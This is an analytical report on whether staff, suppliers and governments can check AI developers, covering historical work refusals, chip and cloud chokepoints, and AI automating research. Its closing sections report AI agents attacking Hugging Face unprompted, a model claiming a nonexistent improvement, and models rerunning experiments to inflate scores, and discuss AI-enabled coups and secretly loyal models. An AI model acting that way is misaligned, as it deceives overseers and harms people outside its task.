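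**The Iranian oil strikes.** Oil provided most of the Iranian state's revenue. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by about 37,000 workers at the national oil company cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The government offered higher pay, but many strikers also wanted an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners. In November, a new military government sent soldiers to the oilfields, arrested organisers and forced many people back to work. Production partly recovered, but the strike resumed in December and exports had stopped by the end of the month. The soldiers could guard the refineries and make people turn up, but could not run the refineries at their normal rate themselves.

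The Shah left Iran in January 1979, and the monarchy fell in February after the army declared itself neutral. Millions of people had been demonstrating, and strikes had closed banks, customs offices and newspapers. The oil workers' strike meant the government could not wait for the protests to end, but nobody can say how long the government would have lasted if they had kept working. The oil workers agreed to produce enough fuel for Iranian homes, which reduced the harm to their supporters. The new rulers later suppressed the workers' independent councils. As *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) says of recent youth protests, removing a leader is often far easier than solving the problems that made people protest.

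In September 1973, Chilean air force jets bombed the presidential palace during the coup that brought General Pinochet to power. The following March, Bob Fulton, an inspector at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, noticed that engines waiting for servicing came from the same type of jet. He refused to work on them, and his colleagues and union supported him. The workers carried on with everything else, so the company lost very little, whereas trying to make them service the engines might have stopped the whole factory.

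The engines stayed in the yard until 1978, when lorries took them away at night. The documentary *Nae Pasaran* (2018) argues that the refusal helped to ground much of Chile's fleet of these jets. This is plausible because few factories could overhaul the engine, but the air force also faced arms restrictions. Britain stopped approving new arms sales to Chile in 1974, and the US Congress banned them in 1976. Pinochet stayed in power until 1990. The workers had set out to withhold one service, and they certainly did so for four years.

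**Polaroid.** In 1970, two Black employees of Polaroid in Massachusetts, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, discovered that South Africa was using the company's instant photographs in the passbooks that controlled where Black people could live and work. They formed a small group, demanded that Polaroid leave the country and called for a boycott of its products. The company sent a delegation to South Africa, and by January 1971 it had promised to stop selling to the government there and said its local distributor would pay Black workers better. It fired Hunter in February, and Williams also left.

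Polaroid continued to do business in South Africa for nearly seven years. In November 1977, an employee of its distributor leaked records showing secret deliveries to the government. American campaigners passed the records to the press, and Polaroid ended its arrangement with the distributor within days. By then the police had killed hundreds of people in the Soweto uprising of 1976 and the activist Steve Biko had died in custody, so every American company in South Africa was under pressure. Polaroid also made only a tiny part of its sales there.

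Hunter and Williams had almost no power to disrupt production, and their campaign alone did not make Polaroid leave. But it pressured the company into making a promise, and leaked records later proved that the company had broken it. Without that promise, the deliveries would have been an embarrassing but ordinary sale. Staff who persuade an AI developer to publish a specific commitment may similarly make a later disclosure more damaging, even if they never go on strike.

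**The Manhattan Project petition.** The physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade the American government to develop the atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. After Germany's defeat, he and 69 other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition to President Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb against Japan unless the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had rejected them.

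The final version of the petition is dated July 17, 1945, the day after the first successful test. The signatories did not threaten to stop work, and a threat would have had little effect because the Chicago laboratory had finished its main contribution and other sites were assembling the bombs. Secrecy also prevented them from appealing to Congress or the press. They sent the petition through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, held it for about a week. Truman almost certainly did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on August 6.

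Prompt delivery might not have changed anything. Senior officials had already recommended using the bomb, and a panel of leading scientists had told them in June that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The Chicago scientists were divided. In a July poll of 150 of them, 46% chose the most popular option, a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender.

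One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. The project continued without him. He had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not encourage anyone else to follow.

### What carries over to companies

Success rates for campaigns against governments are very weak evidence of how a staff campaign at a company would fare. Chenoweth notes that the figures exclude thousands of campaigns from the same period for other goals, including labour rights and corporate accountability, because comparable data are not widely available. *Towards strategic rioting?*, an essay on protest tactics, argues that the findings can nevertheless be applied to campaigns within political systems, such as the American civil rights movement. This is reasonable for the explanations of why campaigns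 succeed, such as the value of wide participation, but not for the success rates.

It is unclear whether refusing to cooperate should work better against companies or against dictators. A developer can delay a release and stay in business, whereas a dictator who gives in may end up in exile or prison. A developer also cannot use lethal force against employees who refuse. But it can dismiss them, hire others or move the work abroad, while Kapp could not replace the population of Germany.

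The best-known number from this research applies especially poorly to employees of AI developers. Chenoweth found that governments almost always gave way when at least 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign's peak event. Waging Nonviolence notes that groups such as Extinction Rebellion have, controversially, built this rule into their strategies, although it came mostly from campaigns against governments in poorer countries. The rule has also failed in Bahrain and Brunei. At an AI developer with 5,300 employees, 3.5% would be about 186 people. More than that share of Google DeepMind's employees signed a 2024 letter against military contracts, without success. A letter from 186 employees need not interrupt anything, whereas a campaign involving 3.5% of a large country's population would bring millions of people into the streets.

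Defections are a more useful comparison. Soldiers' defections matter because a government relies on soldiers when everyone else refuses to obey. A company similarly relies on managers to discipline strikers, and on other engineers or contractors to take over the strikers' work. If those people also refuse, the company has few options left, as happened in the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, which senior executives joined. A safety campaign would therefore gain more from persuading the few people who could replace the strikers than from collecting hundreds of signatures in unrelated departments.

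Employers can learn from past protests just as governments have. After staff protests in 2018, Google announced that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, but in 2024 it dismissed employees over sit-ins. Using several contractors or laboratories in different countries has a similar effect to bringing in foreign troops, because the replacements have weaker ties to the people on strike. This is true even if the company does it for ordinary business reasons.

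Scarce skills, wide participation and outside allies each helped in some of the five cases, but none was always necessary or sufficient. The German strikers included millions of people with ordinary skills. At East Kilbride, a handful of specialists were enough because their coworkers supported them. The Manhattan Project scientists had some of the scarcest skills in the world, but they did not withhold them, and made their appeal only once the work was done. Five well-known cases cannot show how much each condition adds, particularly since successful refusals are more likely to be remembered. The conditions are still a better guide than a percentage, because there is a clear reason for each to matter at a company too, at least while it needs people to do the work.

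The evidence on allies is mixed. Stephan and Chenoweth found that neither foreign governments' aid nor international sanctions made nonviolent campaigns significantly more likely to succeed, perhaps because outside help can discourage local people from taking part. The allies who helped in the five cases gave more specific support. The elected German government gave the strikers a lawful authority to defend, and American campaigners got the Polaroid records into the newspapers. Staff at an AI developer would probably benefit most from allies with powers they lack, such as a regulator that can inspect a model or a large customer willing to cancel a contract.

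Almost everyone could see that Kapp had no right to govern, which gave the German strikers an advantage that employees of an AI developer would usually lack. A chief executive who approves a risky release is normally using powers that the board has lawfully granted, and colleagues may honestly disagree about the risk. A refusal would be easier to justify, and would probably attract more people, if the company had broken the law, lied to a regulator or abandoned its own published rules.

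A staff campaign also needs someone who can make a deal. Chenoweth and Cebul observe that leaderless movements mobilise quickly and are hard to suppress, but struggle to make credible promises in negotiations. A developer that offered to delay a release by a month, for example, would want to know that the strike would then end. DeepMind's organisers, who avoid having visible leaders, could reduce this problem by letting the union negotiate for them.

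Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. Safety practices can weaken gradually, as democracies can, with slightly less testing before each release and no single decision that seems to justify a strike. By the time the danger is obvious, the model may already be trained, and its creators may have no more power over it than Szilard had over the bomb. Staff could agree in advance to stop work if certain events occur, such as the company skipping a particular test or excluding outside evaluators. They would then know when to act, as the German unions did when the Kapp Putsch began on March 13, 1920, and they could choose events that would occur while the company still needs their work.

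## Dependence on chips, cloud services, power and data, and who can interrupt them

AI developers also need the work of many people they do not employ. Their models run on chips that other companies make, often in data centres that other companies own, and are trained partly on examples that outside workers write or grade. Anyone who can withhold a critical input, meaning something a developer needs and cannot quickly get elsewhere, has leverage over that developer, at least in theory.

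A developer's models stop at once if it loses its electricity or its cloud account, but if new chips stop arriving, the models keep running on the old ones and the developer grows more slowly. The replacement times in the table are rough.

| Input | Main suppliers | If supply stops | Time to replace | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone for the most advanced kind | Chip output grows more slowly, after a delay | Many years | Engineers and technicians, with active unions in the Netherlands |
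| Advanced chip-making | TSMC, for nearly all AI chips | No new chips after a few months | Years | Engineers and technicians, mostly without unions |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Fewer new chips within months | A year or more | Plant workers, with strong unions in South Korea |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD | The next generation comes late | Years | Engineers, with few unions |
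| Cloud and data centres | A handful of large companies | Models stop at once | Weeks to many months | Technicians and software engineers, with few unions |
| Electricity | Local utilities, sometimes on-site generators | Models stop when backup power runs out | Days to years | Utility workers and electricians, often in unions |
| Ratings and examples | Many competing contractors | Later models may be worse | Days or weeks, longer for experts | Contractors, with weak organisations |
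| Published text | Many publishers and websites | Later models know less about recent events | Often irreplaceable, but developers keep copies | Journalists and authors, some in unions |

### From lithography to finished chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the tiniest features on chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, describes one that weighs 165 tons. ASML needed roughly two decades to turn the technology into a product, so a chip maker that lost access could not find another supplier. But chip plants can keep using the machines they have, at least until they need ASML's engineers or spare parts, so a strike at ASML's factory would take a long time to affect an AI developer.

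ASML's employees have shown that they can organise. In January 2026 the company announced 1,700 job cuts, 1,400 of them in the Netherlands, on the day it reported a profit of nearly €10 billion. In March, hundreds of employees spent their lunch break at a union protest outside the headquarters, according to Omroep Brabant's *441 ontslagen bij ASML in plaats van de eerder aangekondigde 1400* (2026). The unions reached an agreement with ASML in May but walked out of further talks in November. Nieuws.nl's *ASML* (2026) reports that they objected to a delay in the reorganisation, which gave redundant staff less time to find other work. On December 3 ASML said that only 441 people in the Netherlands would have to leave. It said it had created new positions and needed the staff because it was still growing, so it is unclear how much the unions achieved.

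The Dutch union FNV also announced a July strike by workers at ASML and other manufacturers, this time against government plans to cut social security, as Omroep Brabant's *Medewerkers van ASML en DAF staken vrijdag om kabinetsplannen* (2026) reported. Neither dispute was about how customers use the chips.

The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make nearly all AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Most of its plants are in Taiwan. Its first plant in Arizona took more than three years to go from groundbreaking to mass production, even with TSMC's own experts. TSMC's workers hold one of the strongest positions in the supply chain, but they have little organisation to help them use it because the company has long operated in Taiwan without a significant union.

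TSMC also joins each processor to its memory, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the capacity for TSMC's main packaging method, but only about 12% of the most advanced chip production. TSMC could in principle make more AI processors by making fewer phone chips. Diverting packaging and memory from other products would add little, because AI chips already use almost all of both.

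The main bottleneck also changes over time. According to Epoch AI, it was chip packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. By late 2025 it was probably memory. Workers who could delay the whole industry one year may therefore have much less leverage the next, even if their jobs have not changed.

High-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory, is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix's share of the market at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 64% a year earlier, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. A stoppage at Samsung would therefore affect about twice as large a share of the market as it would have in mid-2025. Customers cannot switch makers quickly because they test each new product first. Samsung reportedly needed about 18 months to get Nvidia's approval for one generation.

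Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, but some of its customers now design their own. Broadcom supplies Google's in-house chips, and the computing power of those it shipped doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to an estimate on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. These chips make Google less dependent on Nvidia, but they still need TSMC's plants and the same scarce memory as Nvidia's. A strike by chip designers would be slow to take effect, because TSMC could keep making chips from finished designs and customers might notice nothing until the next generation was late.

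### Losing a quarter's chips

The growth rate of chip sales shows how much a long stoppage could slow AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it doubles every nine months and rises about 26% each quarter.

Suppose that this rate had always held and that nobody had ever retired a chip. If the latest quarter's sales count as 1, the total stock is

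1 + 1/1.26 + 1/1.26² + … = 1 / (1 − 1/1.26) ≈ 4.85

The latest quarter's sales then make up 1/4.85 of the installed stock, or about 21%. If a strike, an earthquake or a blockade had prevented all of those sales, the stock would be the same size as three months earlier, and every model already in use could keep running.

The two assumptions are wrong but hardly affect the result. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and assuming that pace for all the years before 2024 would raise the 21% by only about one percentage point. Discarding every chip more than four years old would change it even less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* likewise describes retirements as a minor factor, because most of the stock is new. It also notes that delivered chips can take time to install, so the loss would affect developers somewhat later.

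The effect after that depends on how production resumes. If later sales continued on their old schedule, the missing chips would equal only about 8% of the stock a year later, because the stock would have grown 2.5-fold. If the stoppage instead delayed every later delivery by three months, the stock would remain 21% below its old path. Neither outcome would pause AI development, though three months could give evaluators or legislators useful time.

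### Samsung's strikes and near-strikes

Samsung Electronics had its first strike in July 2024. Its largest union at the time, which had about 30,000 members, roughly a quarter of the company's Korean workforce, called a three-day stoppage over pay and bonuses. The union reported more than 6,500 participants and then extended the strike indefinitely. Samsung said that production had not suffered. The strikers returned in early August without an agreement. Chip plants are highly automated, and most employees had stayed at work.

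The second confrontation came in a much more favourable market. According to Counterpoint Research, the market for DRAM, the type of memory that includes high-bandwidth memory, was almost five times as large in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. A newer union had become the first to represent a majority of Samsung's employees, and it announced a general strike for May 21. Its leader, Choi Seung-ho, had told supporters that an 18-day strike would cost 18 trillion won in operating profit, or about $0.7 billion a day.

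Samsung settled with the union on May 20. Kwon (2026), in *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*, reports that the agreement gave memory division staff a special bonus linked to the company's results, and that 80% of members who voted approved it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, union chair Choi Seung-ho denied that the union had negotiated on the premise of a strike. The talks had lasted five or six months, which is consistent with that denial, but the company can hardly have ignored a strike threat of that size with one day left.

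The union's success then divided its members. Some chip workers stood to receive up to 100 times as much as colleagues who make smartphones, and about 18,000 members left, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). By September the union was trying to win over employees in Samsung's other chip divisions (Lee, *Samsung Union Courts Non-Memory Staff to Regain Majority Amid Pushback*, 2026). In November employees were forming a sixth union, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026). A union on the consumer side has demanded extra compensation worth 1,000 Samsung shares per employee (Lee, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*, 2026).

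The next round may be harder for the memory workers even if they stay united. Kwon reports that the labour ministry has since issued guidance under which workers cannot bring an industrial dispute over bonuses set as a fixed share of profits. Choi maintains that the two sides can still negotiate over such bonuses.

A strike can be extremely expensive for Samsung and barely noticeable to an AI developer. Suppose an 18-day strike had stopped all of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory production, nobody else could make up the loss, and the supply of AI chips fell in proportion. Eighteen days is about 20% of a quarter, and Samsung has 33% of the market. The installed stock of AI chips would have been about 1.4% smaller (0.20 × 0.33 × 21%), or less than 3% smaller if we double the loss to allow for a slow restart. Workers had enough leverage to get a raise, but to slow AI they would have needed to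 stop several companies for months.

Workers outside the chip industry can also interrupt its expansion. In June 2026, a strike by South Korean workers who transport ready-mixed concrete disrupted the construction of plants for Samsung and SK Hynix (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). Builders cannot stockpile wet concrete because it sets within hours, so a strike can disrupt their work even though neither concrete nor the skill to drive a mixer is scarce. Such delays affect chips that the plants would have made a year or more later.

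### Cloud services, data centres and electricity

A cloud company can stop a customer's service almost immediately. In January 2021 Amazon gave Parler, a social network, about a day's notice that it would stop hosting the site because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for more than a month. A frontier AI developer would have far more trouble finding another provider, since it needs hundreds of thousands of scarce chips and might have to adapt its software to a different kind of chip. But a cloud company would probably be more reluctant to cut it off, because it is a much more valuable customer, with long contracts and expensive lawyers.

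Some developers, such as Google, own much of their computing capacity, while others rent it, even from competitors. In a list of record-breaking data centres, Epoch AI names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the maker of the rival model Grok. Anthropic also uses a large Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Because Anthropic rents from several owners, no single one can stop all of its work, but each could still cause a serious shortage.

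The technicians who maintain these sites have much less power than the companies that own them. A data centre needs few people to run it, and many of them work for contractors and few belong to unions. If they all walked out, the computers would stay on, but failed parts would accumulate. A large training run might suffer within days because it depends on thousands of chips working together, while a chatbot could run for longer on the machines that still worked.

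In most automated services, the owner can switch the machines off, but strikers only stop maintaining them, and the machines usually keep running. An employee who shut down a cluster in protest would be committing sabotage, probably a crime, and no law on strikes would protect them.

AI developers also depend on electricity. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at tens of gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Without power the models stop, though batteries and diesel generators can keep many sites running for hours or days. Utility workers in many countries have strong unions, but a work stoppage does not always cause a blackout. In July 2012 the New York electricity company Con Edison locked out about 8,000 workers in a contract dispute. Managers kept the power on for almost four weeks, and the two sides settled as storms approached.

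Energy workers have occasionally gone further. During protests over pensions in March 2023, French unionists cut the power to a district north of Paris that included the national stadium and building sites for the Olympics. They could choose their target fairly precisely, which is rare for a stoppage. But switching off the power carried legal risks, and everyone else in the district lost power too.

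Electricians have leverage over new data centres, which cannot open until someone connects them to power. A developer can avoid part of the wait for a grid connection by installing gas turbines, but it needs workers to install those too.

### Data workers and raters

The companies that hire data workers for AI developers compete with one another, and their customers can leave quickly. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest of these companies. Google and OpenAI then reportedly moved to end their business with it, and OpenAI still released GPT-5 in August.

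Workers who do the simpler tasks are easy to replace. In 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, whose employees in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter. TIME reported that they took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama ended the contract eight months early, in February 2022, but losing the whole supplier evidently did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT that November.

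Kenyan workers have organised since then, though mostly without strikes. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on AI systems or moderated content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. Data workers launched a separate group, the Data Labelers Association, in early 2025, and Computer Weekly reported that more than 300 people joined in its first week. Neither the union nor the association is known to have delayed an AI model.

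Companies can also move the work elsewhere. In March 2024 Scale AI's platform Remotasks stopped offering tasks in Kenya, and people who had relied on it lost their income within days. Facebook moderators also lost their income when Sama gave up moderation in 2023 and Meta turned to another contractor. More than 180 of them sued, and Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that they could bring their case against Meta in Kenya. They have got further by suing than they could have by refusing to work, because Meta was already moving the work to another contractor.

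Raters in the United States are better paid but not much more secure. In 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers for Google's chatbot Bard through the contractor Appen, wrote to Congress that raters had too little time to check answers and that this could make Bard dangerous. Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five colleagues shortly afterwards, citing business conditions. The Alphabet Workers Union said Appen took them back after the union complained to the National Labor Relations Board. Google ended its contract with Appen in early 2024. The contract had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and the union said at least 2,000 raters lost their work.

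The pattern recurred at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor. In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people during a dispute about pay and conditions. They had rated and improved answers from Gemini and other products. Two of them complained to the Board that the company had dismissed them for speaking up. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, not Google, employed the raters. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using their ratings to train a system that could rate answers automatically. Google released Gemini 3 that November, with no obvious delay from losing these experienced raters.

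Specialists may have a better bargaining position. A developer that wants examples from surgeons or mathematicians has fewer people to choose from, and most of them have other work. But they have little reason to strike, since they can take fewer tasks instead, and the contractor may not notice whether they are doing so in protest or because they are busy.

Publishers can restrict developers' access to text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that within about a year, websites had fully restricted roughly 5% of the text in a large web collection often used for training, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites. Such restrictions mainly deny developers new material, because developers can keep what they have already copied unless a court orders otherwise. Journalists' unions can press employers over licensing deals, but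 a newspaper's owner usually decides whether to sell the archive.

### The Tesla strike in Sweden

Workers in Sweden are unusually well placed to support those at another company, because sympathy action is legal and most workers belong to unions. The dispute with Tesla tested what such support can achieve against an employer determined to resist.

On October 27, 2023, mechanics in the union IF Metall went on strike to make Tesla's Swedish subsidiary sign a collective agreement. Accounts differ on how many took part at first. Social Europe gives about 40 at ten workshops, while The Next Web's *Tesla ended Sweden's longest strike by buying out every last striker* gives about 120 at seven. Both give a later figure of around 80 strikers.

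Dockers refused to unload Tesla's cars, electricians refused to repair its workshops and charging stations, and postal workers stopped its deliveries, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk calls strikes 'insane' as Swedish workers take on Tesla* (2023). The postal action also held up the licence plates Tesla needed to put new cars on the road. Fortune (2023) reported that within weeks a court temporarily gave the company the right to collect the plates itself.

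Fourteen unions from four countries took part in the dispute and issued about 100 notices of industrial action. Tesla found a way round most of them. It moved cars by lorry and passenger ferry when dockers blocked the usual ships, and brought in mechanics from its workshops in at least 14 European countries. When a Swedish factory stopped making a safety component for Tesla, the company had the part made abroad. Social Europe's article, which sympathises with the strikers, adds that Tesla lost every lawsuit it brought over the dispute except one that is still before the Supreme Court, but these losses did not make it sign an agreement.

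In 2026 IF Metall tried a riskier tactic called a "yo-yo strike", which apparently meant sending strikers back to work so that they could walk out again. Tesla used the opportunity to offer them money to leave, according to Dagens Arbete's *Simon Petersson om den kritiserade jojo-strejken* (2026). Petersson, the union's chief negotiator, said the union knew the risk but had to escalate. Once Tesla had bought out every striking member, the union ended all action on August 19, 2026, after 1,027 days and without an agreement.

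*IF Metall's Tesla Sweden strike ends after nearly three years* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the union called the outcome a failure but said Tesla had improved conditions during the strike. A Swedish researcher quoted in *Tesla-streiken er over. Forbundsleder tar selvkritikk* (Slørdal, 2026) thinks the union was partly to blame. About 40% of its members at Tesla never joined the strike, so many workshops had mechanics even before replacements arrived.

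An AI developer could copy much of what Tesla did. It could move computing work to data centres in other countries much faster than Tesla could drive cars round a blocked port. It could also afford to buy out 80 people, and severance deals with confidentiality clauses, like those Tesla used, would stop them from talking as well as from striking. A new data centre would be more vulnerable than a running service. Swedish grid operators refused to connect some of Tesla's charging stations, and a large data centre that cannot get a connection has fewer alternatives than a company that needs to hire a lorry.

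### Whose leverage it is

A supplier, its government and its workers can each interrupt an AI developer's supply of chips, cloud services, power or data, but they need different things to do so. A cloud company's managers need only decide to stop service, though they may also need a contract clause that allows it. A government needs legal authority. Workers need enough colleagues to join them, money to live on and a law that lets them act. Both the United States and Britain ban nearly all secondary action by unions, meaning action against employers that are not party to the dispute.

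Governments have used their leverage most. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening and loosening the rules several times. The restrictions are effective, but smugglers still get chips through. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. A strike committee would find it much harder than the American government does to keep chips from a determined buyer.

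A government can also act against a developer in its own country, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, so American authorities could inspect or shut down most of it without another country's help. They could do so to enforce safety rules, or to punish a company for insisting on them.

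Suppliers rarely want to cut off a good customer. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54–62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has figures, and that spending is revenue for the suppliers. A supplier that refuses to sell mostly helps its own competitors, unless a regulator orders the refusal or a scandal makes the customer an embarrassment.

Suppliers' workers are not known to have gone on strike over the safety of AI models. The disputes at ASML, Samsung and Tesla were about jobs, bonuses and a collective agreement. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI, but they were protecting their own work, not trying to change how developers build models. Stackhouse's warning, a letter rather than a stoppage, came closer to a safety protest.

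Workers at chip and cloud companies have good reasons not to strike over the dangers of AI. A memory worker in South Korea has no special knowledge of a model's dangers and would lose wages to prevent a harm that everyone shares. A strike would also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, because Samsung's memory goes into phones and cars, TSMC makes chips for medical equipment, and hospitals use the same cloud companies as AI developers. A general chip shortage would favour the developers that already have the most chips, and a developer short of computing power might take it from safety research before delaying a product.

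Staff at a supplier could do more by persuading their employer to use its leverage. In 2025, after leaks that came partly from its own staff, Microsoft stopped providing some services to an Israeli military unit without interrupting service to other customers. A cloud company could likewise write safety conditions into its contracts with AI developers, such as outside testing before a release. Its engineers are well placed to notice when a customer breaks these conditions, but they would still depend on their managers to enforce the contract against one of the company's largest customers.

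## Dependence on staff as AI takes over their work

An AI developer's own researchers can disrupt its work much sooner than its suppliers' workers can, but only while the company needs them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider what happens when leaders no longer need people. They write mainly about small groups seizing control of a country, but their argument also applies to an executive who wants to conceal an accident or release a dangerous model:

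1. People who abuse power have needed many others to carry out their orders.
2. Some of those others refuse, or reveal what is going on.
3. AI can increasingly do their work.
4. AI systems may obey whoever controls them, whatever the order.
5. The need for human cooperation, an old check on power, therefore weakens.

Seizing power takes fewer helpers than keeping it. The political scientists Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded, often because most soldiers and officials waited to see who would win. Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin in 1920, but his government fell within days after workers went on strike and many civil servants refused to cooperate. Similarly, a chief executive can approve a release alone but has so far needed hundreds of people to build the model.

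Refusals and disclosures are also fairly rare, but the possibility of them can deter wrongdoing. A leader doesn't know in advance who will refuse, and may drop a plan for fear that somebody will. Statistics on exposed wrongdoing leave out those abandoned plans, so even if employees expose only about 4% of frauds at large companies, AI could weaken this check more than that figure suggests.

Employees' ability to act as a check on a company could weaken long before AI can run its research. An executive could give AI only the tasks that people would object to, such as deleting the records of an accident, and leave the rest to employees who notice nothing.

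Whether AI will obey is uncertain. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. A leader who relies on AI to seize power also risks losing that power to the AI. That risk might deter a cautious leader, but an AI that ignores orders for its own reasons would not protect the public. Developers can also remove a model's refusals. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the ordinary model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalties, where developers train a model to serve one person while it seems to serve everyone.

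Courts, voters and competitors would still restrain a leader who no longer needed staff, and they could use AI too. But they usually have to learn of an abuse before they can act on it, and they have often depended on insiders to reveal it.

### How much developers still need their staff

Pay is one sign that leading researchers are hard to replace. In 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered the researcher Matt Deitke about $250 million over four years. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. Companies evidently consider only a few people this hard to replace, so their colleagues have little leverage unless those few join them.

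Researchers at Google DeepMind also told Steinhorn that the technology changes too fast for newcomers to catch up, because a new model may replace the old one before they have finished learning about it. The researchers were union supporters and had a reason to emphasise their own importance, but the company's worries about losing people also suggest that staff are hard to replace.

Losing a few prominent people has not stopped a developer. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two senior research leaders announced their departures on the same day in September 2024, and the company presented o3, a much stronger reasoning model, that December. The colleagues they left behind knew the work, so a whole team leaving together might have done more damage.

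AI has since taken over much of the work that made large teams necessary. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that most people he meets at frontier developers now write code entirely through AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has said that humans make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of its work. The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 describes AI agents that write code, repair research systems and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. This account is compatible with Anthropic's figure if the few decisions left to people are the important ones.

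METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up a developer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the 11-week investigation, which included interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

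Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also thought that the company's July models might already have crossed an earlier warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that assessment.

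None of this directly measures how much a strike would slow Anthropic down. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, Anthropic without AI would work at about 1.2 times its old pace. To judge its staff's leverage, we would need to know how fast it would work without them, which nobody has measured.

If AI makes each of a developer's 100 researchers four times as productive and 70 of them strike, the remaining 30 still get more done than all 100 did before AI (30 × 4 = 120). But the company would be working at 30% of its pace before the strike, while its competitors continue at full speed. It could probably still finish a model that was nearly ready, but over several months it could fall badly behind. AI can thus make each day of a strike more harmful to the company while shortening the time it takes to replace the strikers.

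### Tests of AI research without researchers

Two recent experiments tested whether AI could do AI research alone. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the questions behind two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differs from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI credits and rented computing power. Researchers from the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. The scores were two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

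The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed crashing machines, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. They failed mainly through poor judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half their AI credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying a better approach. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

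In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI set a narrower task, giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 reported one in its write-up.

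Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, although their transcripts showed that they recognised this would inflate the results. Researchers therefore had to check everything themselves, which is one reason a developer still needs people who can tell a real improvement from a lucky one. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, which they had probably learned about in training.

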